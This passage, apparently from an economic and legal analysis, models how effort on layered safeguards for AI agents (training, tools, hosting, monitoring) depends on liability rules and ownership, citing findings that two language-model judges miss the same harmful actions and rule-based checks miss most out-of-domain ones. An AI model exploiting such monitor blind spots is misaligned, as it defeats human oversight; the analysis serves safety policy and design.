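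This works only if the intruder can't get the key. The agent has to read emails to process them, so an intruder on the machine where it runs might see them unencrypted. The tool builder could limit the damage by decrypting only the message the agent needs.

Closing a bypass also changes which legal rule is suitable. The host's and the tool builder's efforts now add up on this route, so either could free ride on the other. To address this, a court or contract could make the one with the cheaper safeguard responsible for the loss.

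A client can also require layers that work in different ways, so that their benefits add up instead of overlapping. A contract might require at least one check to use fixed rules, because Yang found that two language-model judges tend to miss the same harmful actions. But a different kind of check can still be a poor one, and Yang's rules missed more than half of the harmful actions in areas they weren't designed for. The contract should therefore tie payment for a new check to the harmful actions it catches that the other checks miss.

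### One owner for every layer

If one company owned all four layers, it would bear the whole loss of 170 and pay for all the effort, so it would choose the optimal effort under either rule. It wouldn't need to reassure or compensate a reluctant host, because the host would be one of its own departments. It could also change several safeguards at once without negotiating with other companies.

A company that owns every layer still ignores losses to outsiders unless the law makes it pay for them. It may also use similar models and methods in every layer, so that they share blind spots. Nobody independent is left to notice when it skimps on safety, and customers could become dependent on a few very large companies. Kahn warns that strict liability might itself push AI companies into their customers' businesses, perhaps because a company that must pay for every accident would rather control the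 whole product.

Keeping one layer separate would preserve most of the benefit of single ownership. Suppose one company owns training, tools and hosting, while the monitoring operator remains independent. The combined company has a stake of 130 and pays 15 to raise all three of its layers by one unit, so under the weakest-link rule it would be willing to raise them to 2.16. The operator would raise its layer only to 2.08, so their best equilibrium is 2.08. Reliability would then be 87.5 percent, compared with 88 percent under a single owner and 50 percent with four separate companies.

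Also, only two parties would be left to coordinate, and pairs coordinate much better than larger groups. Even the potential function, which predicted almost no safety for the four companies, predicts an effort of 1.43 and a reliability of 76 percent for these two.
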